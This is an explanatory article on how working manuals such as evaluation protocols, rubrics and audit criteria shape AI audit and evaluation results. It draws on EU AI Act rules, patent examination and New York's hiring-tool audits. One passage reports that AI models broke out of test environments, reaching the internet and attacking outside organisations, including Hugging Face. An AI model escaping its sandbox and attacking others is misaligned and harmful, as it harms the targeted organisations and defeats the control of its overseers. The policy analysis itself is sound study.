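# Working manuals in AI audits and evaluations, and how far they decide the results

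## What a working manual is and where it sits between the law and a test result

In the assessment of artificial intelligence (AI), a working manual is any document that sets out how evaluators, auditors or red teamers do the job and judge the result. It may be called a protocol, audit criteria, a rubric, a checklist or a brief, among other names. Working manuals exist because laws on AI are broad. A statute may require a company to test its model for dangerous abilities, but someone still has to choose the questions, the number of tries the model gets and the score that counts as dangerous. On one view, those choices affect the result more than the law does.

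### Evaluations, audits and red teaming

An evaluation is a set of tasks that testers give to an AI model to measure what it can do or tends to do. The tasks might be answering two hundred questions about virology or breaking into a simulated office network. The manual for this work is the evaluation protocol. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, has a guide called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guide defines a protocol as the full set of operating procedures for an evaluation, from choosing items to scoring outputs.

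Part of the protocol covers elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a model shows the ability being tested. Without elicitation, a model may score low because the prompt was poor, not because it lacks the ability. Another part covers grading. When a question has no single right answer, graders use a rubric, a written scale of what an answer must contain to earn each score. The grader may be a human expert or an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers.

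An audit is an independent check of a company or system against stated criteria, and it ends in an opinion. These audit criteria are the standards auditors use to decide whether the company has met each duty. If a law requires a company to handle complaints promptly, the criteria must define whether that means within two days or twenty, and what share of complaints must meet that deadline. Auditors may also use a checklist of records to collect and controls to inspect.

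Red teaming is an attempt by testers to make a system fail or cause harm. Because red teamers have to improvise, their manual is usually a looser brief that lists the harms to look for, the tools they may use, the time they have and what counts as a success. Some official texts list red teaming as a method of evaluation, while others treat it separately. Whatever the method, the evaluated party is the company whose system or conduct is being examined.

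### The layers and whom they bind

Several layers of text sit between a legislature and a test score, and the EU's rules for the most advanced AI models include all of them.

| Layer | EU example | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Article 55 of the AI Act | Companies that provide the most advanced models |
| Implementing rule | Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 | The Commission, its appointed experts and companies under investigation |
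| Code of practice or standard | Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Companies that sign, for as long as they stay signed |
| Working manual | The protocol for one evaluation | The people who run the test, through their job or contract |
| Result | A score set against a risk threshold | Nobody by itself, though a company that has signed the Code must act on it |

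The top two layers are formal rules, meaning legally binding texts. Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate such models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

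The Code of Practice is guidance, an official text that directs practice without legally binding the public. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A company may withdraw its signature at any time. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing the Code, the Commission focuses its enforcement for companies that adhere to the Code on whether they keep to it. Other companies must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means, such as a gap analysis that compares their own measures with the Code's, so even companies that never signed may end up measuring themselves against it. They may also face more requests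 for information and for access to their models.

The European Commission's guidelines on the Act are similarly half-binding. The *General FAQ* on the guidelines describes them as "not legally binding" and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice, but it also says the Commission will base enforcement on them.

A harmonised standard, a European technical standard written at the Commission's request, would carry more weight than the Code. A company that complies with one gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume it has met the duties the standard covers. Article 55 allows companies to rely on a code of practice only until such a standard appears. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were due to publish the first ones under the Act in 2026, with a Commission review to follow. Standards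 need not contain the decisive numbers either. Galisai (2026) proposes general standards that define process duties and forms of evidence, and separate profiles that set thresholds and acceptance criteria for each sector.

The think tank interface has called the Code "more or less a manual for compliance". It does serve a company's compliance staff in that way, but a tester could not begin a test with only the Code, so the working manual counts as a separate layer.

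### One duty from the statute to the score

Suppose a developer needs to know whether its new model could help criminals break into computer networks. Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires the developer to evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". As part of the evaluation, the developer must conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks.

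Article 55 therefore requires the developer to test with a protocol that is both standardised and current, but it contains no protocol, no list of tasks and no score above which a model is unacceptable. There was also no standard for developers to follow when the Act became law. A few months later, Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) wrote that no standards yet existed to promote the quality or legitimacy of such evaluations.

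*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) governs access, experts and procedure but prescribes no testing method. The AI Office may also evaluate a model itself under the article set out in the European Commission's *Power to conduct evaluations*, but its officials would then need their own protocol.

The Code narrows things a good deal. Its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that every signatory with a model in this class must assess, and cyber offence is one of them. (The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.) The developer can no longer leave network intrusion off its list. Appendix 3 then requires evaluations of "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three components:

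- **Internal validity:** the results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting, and free from flaws of method that could undermine them.
- **External validity:** the results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test.
- **Reproducibility:** the same data, code and conditions give consistent results, so that other researchers can check them.

Paskov and colleagues had proposed all three, along with a fourth quality, portability, that is absent from the Code's list.

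The Code's glossary gives examples of how a company might demonstrate each quality. They include large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, safeguards against test questions leaking into the training data, and a record of how the test environment differs from the real world. These are sensible, but they are only examples, and none includes a number, so somebody else has to decide how large a sample must be.

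Appendix 3 is firmer on elicitation. The developer must at least match the elicitation skills of the criminals in its own risk scenarios, and must test the model with the kind of tools it will have in expected use. The appendix gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate amount of time for most risks and methods. For much of the rest, the benchmark is the "state of the art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond "best practice". Best practice is defined as what the providers of these models accept as best, so the standard depends partly on the practices of the companies that have to meet it.

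The developer also sets the threshold. Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, each signatory must define its own risk tiers, justify them and add a safety margin. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be above the model's present level. They go into the company's safety framework, a document that sits between the Code and the protocol. A template for such frameworks from METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, repeats the Code's three terms (internal validity, external validity, reproducibility) without making them more specific.

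Only the protocol turns the duty into something a person could carry out. It fixes the break-in tasks, the wording of the prompts, the model's tools, the number of attempts, the grader and the rule for combining attempts into a score. Developers can make these choices differently. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares how developers met the Code's elicitation requirement, records flexible limits on how much text a model may process in cyber evaluations. For chemical and biological evaluations, it records results under pass@5, a rule that counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

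A made-up case shows how much that last rule can affect the result. Say the developer's framework places the next risk tier at half of the tasks solved, and the model has a one-in-five chance of solving each task on any attempt, independent of the other attempts. Testers who average over all attempts will report about 20%. Under pass@5 they will report about 67%, because the chance of failing all five attempts is 0.8⁵, or roughly 33%. If they count a task as solved only when most of the five attempts succeed, the score falls to about 6%. The model reaches the tier under pass@5 but falls well below it under the other two rules, even though the law and the Code are the same in all three cases.

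The Code gives some grounds for choosing among these rules. An intruder can try again after a failure and can usually tell when a break-in has worked, so pass@5 is a better proxy for the real threat than the majority rule. A developer that reported only the majority rule's 6% would struggle to defend the external validity of that result. But no provision favours five attempts over fifty, and with fifty the same model would score almost 100%.

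The developer then compares the score with the tier, allows for the safety margin and decides whether to release the model. It must then report to the AI Office how it ran and scored the evaluation and how it elicited the model's capabilities, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. It is still unclear whether the Office will accept those choices. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that compliance still depends partly on providers' own criteria, and that nothing compels them to disclose, as decisions, what they count as a conclusive evaluation or when they stop testing. The second claim is slightly too strong for signatories, since the Code requires them to record key decisions and produce the record on request. But the Office would see that record only after the developer had made its choices, and it has no binding protocol to compare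 them with.

### The question in dispute

The made-up case shows that a manual can change a result. The stronger claim, that manuals matter more than laws, is a comparison. Write R(L, M, S) for the result an assessor records, whether a pass, a fail or a score, after checking system S under law L with manual M. The thesis is that, for the same system,

|R(L, M₁, S) − R(L, M₂, S)| > |R(L₁, M, S) − R(L₂, M, S)|

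On the left, the manual changes while the law stays fixed, and on the right the reverse happens. If the result is only a pass or a fail, we compare how often each kind of change reverses it.

The answer depends on which alternatives count. An absurd manual can produce any score, and repealing a law can abolish the test, so the comparison is only informative between manuals that a competent assessor could defend under the same law, and between laws that a legislature has passed or might plausibly pass. The formula also somewhat understates the law's effect. When legislators amend a statute and evaluators rewrite their protocols in response, the right-hand side leaves out the effect of that amendment because the manual has changed too. The formula also excludes consequences such as a fine or a withdrawal from the market, which follow from a result and are not part of it. There will be more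 evidence about manuals than about laws, because an evaluator can rerun a test with new settings in an afternoon but can't rerun it under a different statute.

One view is that legislators determine most outcomes, because they settle who faces a test, for which risks and under what penalty. A related view is that access and scope matter most, since an assessor cannot find a fault in a part of the system that the evaluated party keeps out of reach. Others look to the assessors themselves, whose skill, independence and source of income may lead them to different verdicts from the same text. Perhaps neither law nor manual has a separate effect worth measuring, because companies and rule-makers shape their products, documents and rules to fit the manual's requirements, a practice known as writing to the manual. The view that leaves the least role for manuals is that the result depends on the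 system itself, since a dangerous model will fail under any reasonable manual and a harmless one will pass, so that the choice of manual matters only for the cases in between.

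## The case that the manual decides the outcome

The view that working manuals outweigh laws comes from research on public agencies and is decades older than AI evaluation. The evidence covers welfare offices, drug approvals and patents, where researchers have had time to study how officials apply broad laws to their caseloads.

### Policy as what front-line staff do

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky studied people who deliver public services and penalties in person, such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers. He argued that their decisions, their routines and the devices they invent to cope with pressure "effectively become the public policies they carry out". On this account, caseworkers continue to make welfare policy after the legislature passes the statute.

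Lipsky's explanation starts with working conditions. Staff have too many clients, too little money, vague goals and uncertain methods. Teachers with large classes can't respond to each child as they were trained to and feel they should, so they develop ways of handling the whole class. Police officers learn to recognise types of confrontation and respond by type. Each shortcut makes sense for one overloaded worker, but when thousands of workers take similar shortcuts, the result is a policy that nobody enacted. Lipsky mentions the claim that the way agencies run welfare reduces the number of people who seek it. Welfare workers don't usually discourage applicants openly, so if the claim is right, the cause must lie in their ordinary routines.

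Clients seldom correct the pattern, because most can't pick another court or police force, and those who insist on their full rights risk being seen as troublemakers.

Lipsky's book only partly supports the view that the manual decides the outcome. It supports the claim that practice matters more than statute, but he also found agencies acting against their own rules, and a manual is a set of rules. His argument extends to manuals only if managers can make practice follow a text. According to the publisher's summary of the expanded edition, Russell Sage Foundation's *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, managers have found ways, over the years, to bring front-line work closer to agency goals. If supervisors check the work against the manual, the manual supplies the routine. Otherwise, staff improvise, and the manual may matter as little as the statute.

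AI testing includes both kinds of work. Much of an automated evaluation's protocol is computer code, so the test runs exactly as written. A red teamer with a loose brief and a week to work has discretion more like that of Lipsky's police officer.

### Why companies follow texts that do not bind them

A manual can decide outcomes only if the companies under assessment also go along with it. Nicholas Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* examines why companies follow guidance from US agencies. An agency that wants to bind the public must normally publish a draft regulation and take comments on it, but it can issue guidance without those steps because guidance leaves everyone legally free to do something else. A typical agency has 20 to 200 times as many pages of guidance as of regulations, by estimates Parrillo cites.

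Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, interviewed 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017, most of them for 60 to 90 minutes. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, supported the work. About a quarter of the interviewees were agency officials, almost half worked in industry, and a fifth came from campaign groups and unions. Of the 100 who worked outside the agencies, 58 were former officials. The interviews covered eight areas of regulation and went deepest on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Parrillo found interviewees by asking well-connected people for names, then asking those people for more. This is a good way to learn how a little-studied practice works, but it can't measure how often firms depart from guidance.

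Parrillo's study gives four reasons why companies follow agency guidance. The most powerful is a requirement to get approval in advance. A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA accepts that it is safe and effective, and much the same applies to many medical devices. The pressure to follow guidance grows with the value of the approval, the uncertainty about what will earn it, the cost of applying again and the agency's freedom to delay. One former senior FDA official gave Parrillo two rules for applicants: "first, find out what FDA wants", and then "do it and don't argue". Companies design studies costing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars around the guidance, and a trade association official said that they almost always follow even the drafts. Two advocates at Public Citizen, a watchdog group that wants the FDA to be tougher, agreed that the agency has a lot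 of leverage before approval.

The other reasons apply without any approval step:

- A firm under constant supervision will sooner or later break some part of a complex law, so it follows guidance to build up goodwill for that day.
- Large firms now employ compliance officers, whose training and careers give them a particular interest in good relations with the regulator.
- Enforcement is expensive. A firm weighs the chance of detection, the cost of the proceedings whatever their result, the chance of losing and the penalty.

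A firm can ask the agency for an exception, but agencies often refuse. If one company gets an exception, its competitors complain and then ask for the same, and outsiders suspect favouritism. Each request also takes staff time to assess. Agencies therefore end up applying guidance rigidly without intending to bind anyone, and Parrillo thinks critics are mostly wrong to accuse officials of bad faith.

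Some of the best evidence in the study comes from pairs of cases within one agency. Under the Clean Air Act, carmakers can't ship a new model until an EPA office certifies its emissions, and a former senior EPA official said they have to do whatever that office says. Paper mills need a new permit every five years under the same Act, but they push back because the old permit stays valid until the new one arrives, so delay does them little harm. Pesticide makers follow EPA guidance closely until the agency registers their product. After that, they can ignore its later requests because cancelling a registration is slow.

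These comparisons both support and limit the manual thesis. Guidance can govern a company's conduct as tightly as a regulation. But this effect depends on the statute, which determines whether the company needs permission and who bears the cost of delay. Parrillo names several fields where these pressures are weak and firms are less likely to follow guidance, including workplace safety at most employers and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection work.

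### How a manual comes to prevail

Put together, Lipsky's account of staff and Parrillo's account of firms give an argument with four premises:

1. The law uses open-textured terms, meaning words such as "adequate" or "state of the art" that competent people can apply in different ways. The manual picks one way.
2. Supervisors check staff against the manual. An assessor who follows it is safe, while one who departs from it needs a reason and often a signature.
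3. Challenging the manual's reading costs money and time, and the company usually can't get its approval or its clean report in the meantime.
4. The company will face the same assessor again.

If all four hold, the manual's reading prevails, whether or not a court would agree with it. A company will fight only if

pV > C + D + G

where p is its chance of winning, V is what a win is worth compared with simply complying, C is the legal cost, D is the loss from delay and G is the goodwill it expects to lose. Suppose, to invent some figures, that C is $150,000, D is $100,000 and G is $50,000. A company with a 60% chance of winning should fight only if a win is worth more than $500,000. Even a company certain of winning should comply if the stakes are below $300,000. A manual can therefore be plainly wrong about the law and still govern every small case. The sum also leaves out everyone else who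 would benefit from a successful challenge, since they don't share the bill.

A manual may affect a decision without appearing in the official record. The US Department of Agriculture accredits private certifiers, who inspect farms and decide which may use its organic label. It can't issue a warning to a certifier just for departing from its guidance. But according to a former chair of the programme's advisory board, whom Parrillo interviewed, it can issue one under the binding rules, applied as the guidance sets out. Anyone reading the warning would see only a breach of the rules and might conclude that the law had decided the matter.

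American courts do strike down guidance that binds in practice, but they look mainly for mandatory wording, such as "shall" where the agency should have written "may". They almost never strike down guidance just because an agency applies it rigidly. Agencies have responded by drafting more carefully and adding disclaimers.

### The patent examiners' manual

One such disclaimer opens the *Manual of Patent Examining Procedure*, the handbook of the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). In the foreword, the office denies that the manual has "the force and effect of law" and says it does not mean to bind the public in any way. The foreword also says the manual contains procedures that examiners are "required or authorized to follow" in appropriate cases. An inventor may therefore disregard the manual, but must still persuade an examiner who is not free to disregard it. Parrillo's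 eight areas did not include the patent office, but a patent is an approval that an agency grants in advance, so one would expect the same pressure there.

The patent lawyer David Boundy (2018), in *Agency Bad Guidance Practices at the Patent and Trademark Office*, argued that parts of the manual contradict the law and that examiners follow them anyway. Boundy is an advocate in this dispute, and some of his figures are weak. He asked an email list of patent attorneys what share of their time on pending applications they spent on office errors "due to misuse of guidance". The median answer was a little under 50%, and from this he estimated a direct cost of over $1.5 billion a year. But he worded the question as though the errors existed, and people with a grievance were probably the most likely to reply. His specific examples are more useful, because anyone can check the manual's text against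 the regulations.

#### Section 2144.03(C): who has to produce the evidence

An examiner who rejects an invention as obvious normally cites a document showing that the idea, or its parts, already existed. Sometimes the examiner instead takes "official notice", asserting without a document that a fact is common knowledge in the field. Under section 2144.03(C) of the USPTO's *2144 Supporting a Rejection Under 35 U.S.C. 103*, an applicant who disagrees must point out the supposed error and explain why the fact is not common knowledge. A "mere request" for evidence is not enough. If the reply falls short, the examiner treats the fact as admitted, even though no one has proved it.

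Boundy objects that the office always carries the burden of proof, so the applicant should win when neither side has any evidence. He reads the regulation 37 CFR 1.104(d)(2) as letting the applicant simply call for evidence. He also argues that the office cannot legally shift the burden, and that it never adopted the passage through the procedure for making regulations. His best support is a September 2018 decision in which, by his account, the office's own appeal board quoted the manual's wording and placed the burden on the applicant. If he is right about the law, a text without legal force determined who carried the burden, both before the examiner and on appeal.

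The office bases the passage on another regulation, 37 CFR 1.111(b), and on a 1943 court decision, *In re Chevenard*. It cites Boundy's regulation for facts that an examiner knows personally. Boundy replies that *Chevenard* concerned how courts review the office, under a standard since abandoned. *Chevenard* also looks like thin support because, by the manual's own summary, the applicant never demanded any evidence, so the case can hardly settle whether a demand is enough. Still, the office has a regulation to cite, so "misstates the law" may be too strong a charge. It is fairer to say that the law allowed two readings and the manual determined which one examiners would use. The wording was still in the January 2024 revision.

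How much this changes results is less clear. Law firms treat the passage as the test to meet. Mintz's *Rules and Practice Tips Regarding Official Notice* (2017) advises applicants that an adequate objection forces the examiner to produce documents, and warns that an inadequate one may turn the examiner's assertion into an admission. The legal blog post *Traversing Official Notice* calls the standard for objecting low. If so, most applicants with a competent lawyer can meet it by adding a few sentences, and the manual changes the result mainly for those who only ask for evidence. That is hard to reconcile with Boundy's estimate that the passage probably costs over $100 million a year.

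#### Section 1207.04: who decides whether an appeal goes ahead

An applicant who thinks an examiner has misunderstood an invention can appeal to the office's appeal board. If the examiner adds a new reason for rejection in the written answer, 37 CFR 41.39(b), reproduced in USPTO's *1207 Examiner’s Answer*, lets the applicant choose whether to go back to the examiner or continue to the board. Under section 1207.04 of the manual, the examiner can instead reopen the examination to enter a new reason for rejection, with a supervisor's approval. The applicant must then reply or start a new appeal with a complete new brief, although the fees already paid count towards it.

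Boundy argues that this gives the examiner a choice that the regulation reserves for the applicant. He knew of two cases in which an examiner reopened five times before the appeal reached the board, which then ruled for the applicant. By his account, the office argued in court that the power comes from its inherent authority to reconsider its decisions, that the power is consistent with the Patent Act, and that the passage needed no public comment. He answers that any inherent authority belongs to the agency, and that individual examiners have only the powers that valid rules give them.

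The inventor Gilbert Hyatt took the matter to court. According to Justia's *Hyatt v. United States Patent and Trademark Office* (2018), the office had reopened 80 of his rejected applications. He sued over the delay in 2014 and lost. He then petitioned the office to repeal section 1207.04, and sued again in 2016 after it refused. The Federal Circuit, the appeal court for patent cases, ruled against him on 24 September 2018. Mondaq's *What Happens in Vegas Reopening Prosecution Not Inconsistent with Right to Appeal* reports that the court found his claim either out of time or dependent on a mistaken reading of the statute. According to *Hyatt v. PATO*, a summary by the law firm Knobbe Martens, the court read the statute this way because reopening does not deprive applicants of their right to maintain an appeal. Boundy knew of the ruling when he published his article, and had filed a brief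 in the case for several inventors' organisations.

A court has rejected part of Boundy's case, so section 1207.04 is a poor example of a manual overriding a statute. It is still a fair example of how hard it is to overturn a rule in a manual. To the extent that Hyatt's claim failed because it came too late, the court did not need to decide whether he was right. Few applicants would even get as far as a court ruling. Boundy puts the cost of suing at six figures for a single application, and says that the senior officials he raised such problems with all answered "So sue me". Several attorneys who supplied facts for his article asked him to withhold their names because they feared retaliation.

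Section 1207.04 also has a narrower effect than the thesis requires. It affects how long an applicant waits and how much the wait costs. The applicants in Boundy's two cases eventually won, so the manual delayed the result without changing it. A delay of several years may be as bad as a refusal for a start-up that needs a patent to raise money, but delaying a patent is still different from refusing it.

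### A questionnaire for AI in medical devices

The closest AI parallel to a patent examiner's manual is a questionnaire for medical devices that contain AI. In the EU, a manufacturer can't sell most devices above the lowest risk class without a certificate from a notified body, a firm that a national authority has designated to check them. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires software to perform repeatably and reliably in line with its intended use, but it doesn't specify how a manufacturer should show this for a model that learned its behaviour from thousands of scans. The German notified bodies wrote the questionnaire jointly, and Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, later adopted it.

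The questionnaire is a working manual in the strict sense. The assessors wrote it for their own use. It is not a formal rule, because no legislature enacted it, or official guidance, because the assessors work for certification firms. A manufacturer may argue that its device meets the Regulation in some other way, but it has to make that argument to the people who wrote the questions, before it has sold any devices. The drug and device companies Parrillo describes found it foolish to argue in that position.

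Unlike a manufacturer dealing with the FDA, a European manufacturer can choose its notified body, and competition for clients might weaken any one body's demands. A shared questionnaire removes much of the reason to shop around, so its adoption by the European association probably strengthened it more than any change of wording could.

None of this proves that the questionnaire decides who gets a certificate, since a device with poor training data might well fail whatever the assessor asked. Showing that it does would take files in which similar devices were assessed with different questions under the same Regulation and got different results.

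### What the view predicts for AI evaluation

If the manual decides the outcome of AI audits and evaluations, a new protocol is likely to change results more than a new statute does, and companies are likely to put more effort into influencing protocols than into challenging them in court.

If the manual decides the outcome, mistakes should be uniform too. A flawed protocol produces the same error for every model assessed under it, and judging by the patent manual, the flaw could last for years. If individual assessors decided outcomes, one might be too strict and another too lenient, and some of their errors would cancel out.

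Parrillo's findings suggest that the pressure to follow guidance will vary with the legal setting. The EU AI Act does not require a licence for general-purpose models, so a developer can release a model first and answer the AI Office's questions later. This removes the strongest reason to follow guidance, but others remain. A handful of developers deal repeatedly with one office, they employ compliance staff, and the fines are large. They would probably follow the Code of Practice and any protocol the Office favours, but resist when a great deal of money is at stake. The same protocols would be far more powerful under a law that required approval before release.

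Lipsky's work suggests one way the prediction could fail. If evaluators have three weeks to test a model with a protocol that takes six, they will skip part of it, and what they skip may matter more than what the protocol contains. Two teams with the same manual would then reach different verdicts because of their habits and deadlines.

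## The case that law, access and scope decide the outcome

A manual can change a result only if somebody runs the test. That takes a legal power to test or the company's consent, enough access to the system, and a law that covers the system. Sceptics can argue that these conditions decide most outcomes before a tester opens the manual. They can add that many AI audits have no proper manual, and that the best assessors reach conclusions they could not have reached by following one.

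### Access and penalties under the EU AI Act

In July 2026 the European Commission adopted the implementing regulation that specifies what it can demand when it evaluates a general-purpose model. It can ask for the interface that customers' software uses, as well as the source code, the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the servers that run the model, and the means to inspect and alter the system while it works. It can ask for any level of access that the developer gives its own employees. It can also set minimum speeds, so a developer can't comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of test runs.

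The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging of what the testers do. A developer with those logs could read the test questions and train its next model on them.

Access of this kind can change a score as much as any setting in a protocol. A model might be able to solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks but have learned to refuse nearly all of them. Testers using the customer interface might record 5%, while testers with the weights could retrain the model to stop refusing and might record close to 60%. Both teams could be following the same protocol, which requires them to get past refusals by whatever means they have.

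The regulation also affects who does the testing. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it has to consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and what contracts they have had with that developer or any other over at least the previous 12 months. Some of the most experienced testers earn their living from developers, so a strict reading would leave fewer experts to choose from. The developer may object in writing to an expert.

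The Commission can back these demands with fines, a power in force since August 2026. In urgent cases it can act before it opens proceedings. If it sees a risk of serious damage to health or safety and an apparent breach, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, without needing a test score. A developer that receives preliminary findings has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. Its outside lawyers and experts may see the file, but not the Commission's internal documents. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each request for information or access restarts that period, usually up to a limit of ten years.

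None of these rules includes a test method. Defenders of the manual thesis can reasonably count this in their favor, because the regulation gives testers access but somebody must still write the protocol. The access rule also depends on the protocol, since the access must suit the objectives of the evaluation. For example, the Commission would struggle to justify requesting a model's weights if it planned only to ask the model questions.

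The other side can answer that a regulator with these powers gains from leaving the method open, because it can change its tests at any time and developers can't defend themselves by saying they passed a published protocol. Both readings fit the text, so how the AI Office uses the power will matter more than the wording.

The first big dispute under the Act, however, is about models attacking other organisations, not about access or method. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December 2026 or be delayed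 until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The Act exempts research activities, and the incidents happened during tests, so Euronews asked in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already contesting the Act's reach in October.

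If the exemption applies, there will be no case, and the quality of anyone's protocol won't matter. If it doesn't, the Commission will have to show that the companies assessed their risks badly, which will require some account of how a competent developer seals off a test environment. Neither the Act nor the implementing regulation provides one. The law therefore determines whether there is an argument about manuals at all, but the outcome of that argument would probably depend a good deal on the manual used.

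### Who counts as covered in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 gives better evidence on scope, because researchers have counted what employers did. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool.

The city's rules, unusually, specify the metric. For each racial group and sex, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. For tools that score candidates, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group above the median score. The U.S. federal agencies that enforce job discrimination law generally treat a ratio below 0.8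 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratio but sets no minimum.

The rules are much looser about who has to do any of this. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers license the same software. One gives its score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score 30%, one interview 40% and a second interview 30%, so it needs no audit as long as the score never overrules other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool counts, and outsiders can't see the weights.

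Wright and colleagues tried to measure the effect in *Null Compliance* (2024). In October and November 2023, they had 155 Cornell University students look for audit reports and notices as a job seeker would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. The sample was 391 employers, drawn at random from a list of mostly firms that had hired Cornell graduates.

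| | Employers | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| No jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The researchers then wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One firm used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

The data can't show that about 95% of these employers broke the law, because an employer with no report may have no tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may have paid for an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell from a missing report whether the employer complied. The sample also leans towards professional jobs, and because the students never submitted applications, they would have missed any notice sent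 after an application.

Even with those limits, the study supports the scope argument. The researchers found no audit report for 253 of the 267 employers with jobs in the city. For those employers, a different reading of the impact ratio could not have changed a published result, because there was none to change. The law may also have changed conduct without any testing. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers were avoiding the tools altogether even without enforcement. These employers were probably a minority. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the law appears too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour in any meaningful way.

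Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises it. The department relied on complaints, so the Comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's 311 helpline. Three-quarters of the calls were misrouted and never reached the department.

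The department had also checked the bias audits that 32 companies had posted and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits under the same law and found at least 17 potential breaches. Some of these may not be actual breaches, so the true gap may be smaller.

The department had a manual, an "Enforcement Workbook", but its staff hadn't used it or consulted the city's technology office. The Comptroller blamed the poor reviews on these lapses. The case gives each side only partial support. The unused workbook didn't shape the reviews, as one would expect from Lipsky's account of front-line staff. But the gap between one problem and 17 suggests that how assessors conduct a review matters a great deal, even under the same law. Nobody knows whether staff who followed the workbook would have found all 17.

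#### What auditors did with a fixed metric

A stronger reply to the scope argument uses the audits that employers did publish. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit under the law that they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. An impact ratio can't be higher than 1, because the comparator is always the most selected group. But 54% of the audits included at least one ratio above 1, mostly because auditors had interpreted the rules on which groups could serve as the comparator differently.

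Such a difference can move a result across the four-fifths threshold. Suppose a tool selects 50% of a very small group A, 40% of group B and 34% of group C. An auditor who uses A as the comparator reports 0.34/0.50 = 0.68 for group C, which suggests discrimination. An auditor who thinks A is too small uses B instead and reports 0.34/0.40 = 0.85, which doesn't. If the second auditor still lists group A, that group's ratio is 1.25, the kind of impossible figure that appears in the published audits.

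The auditors also differed on data. The rules allow invented "test data" when there isn't enough real data, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one audit the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator, and in another every group in the data had the same selection rate. Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can therefore post an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants.

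Gaps in the data mattered even more. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the rules leave such people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far this could distort the ratios. If a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and x applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between

s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x)

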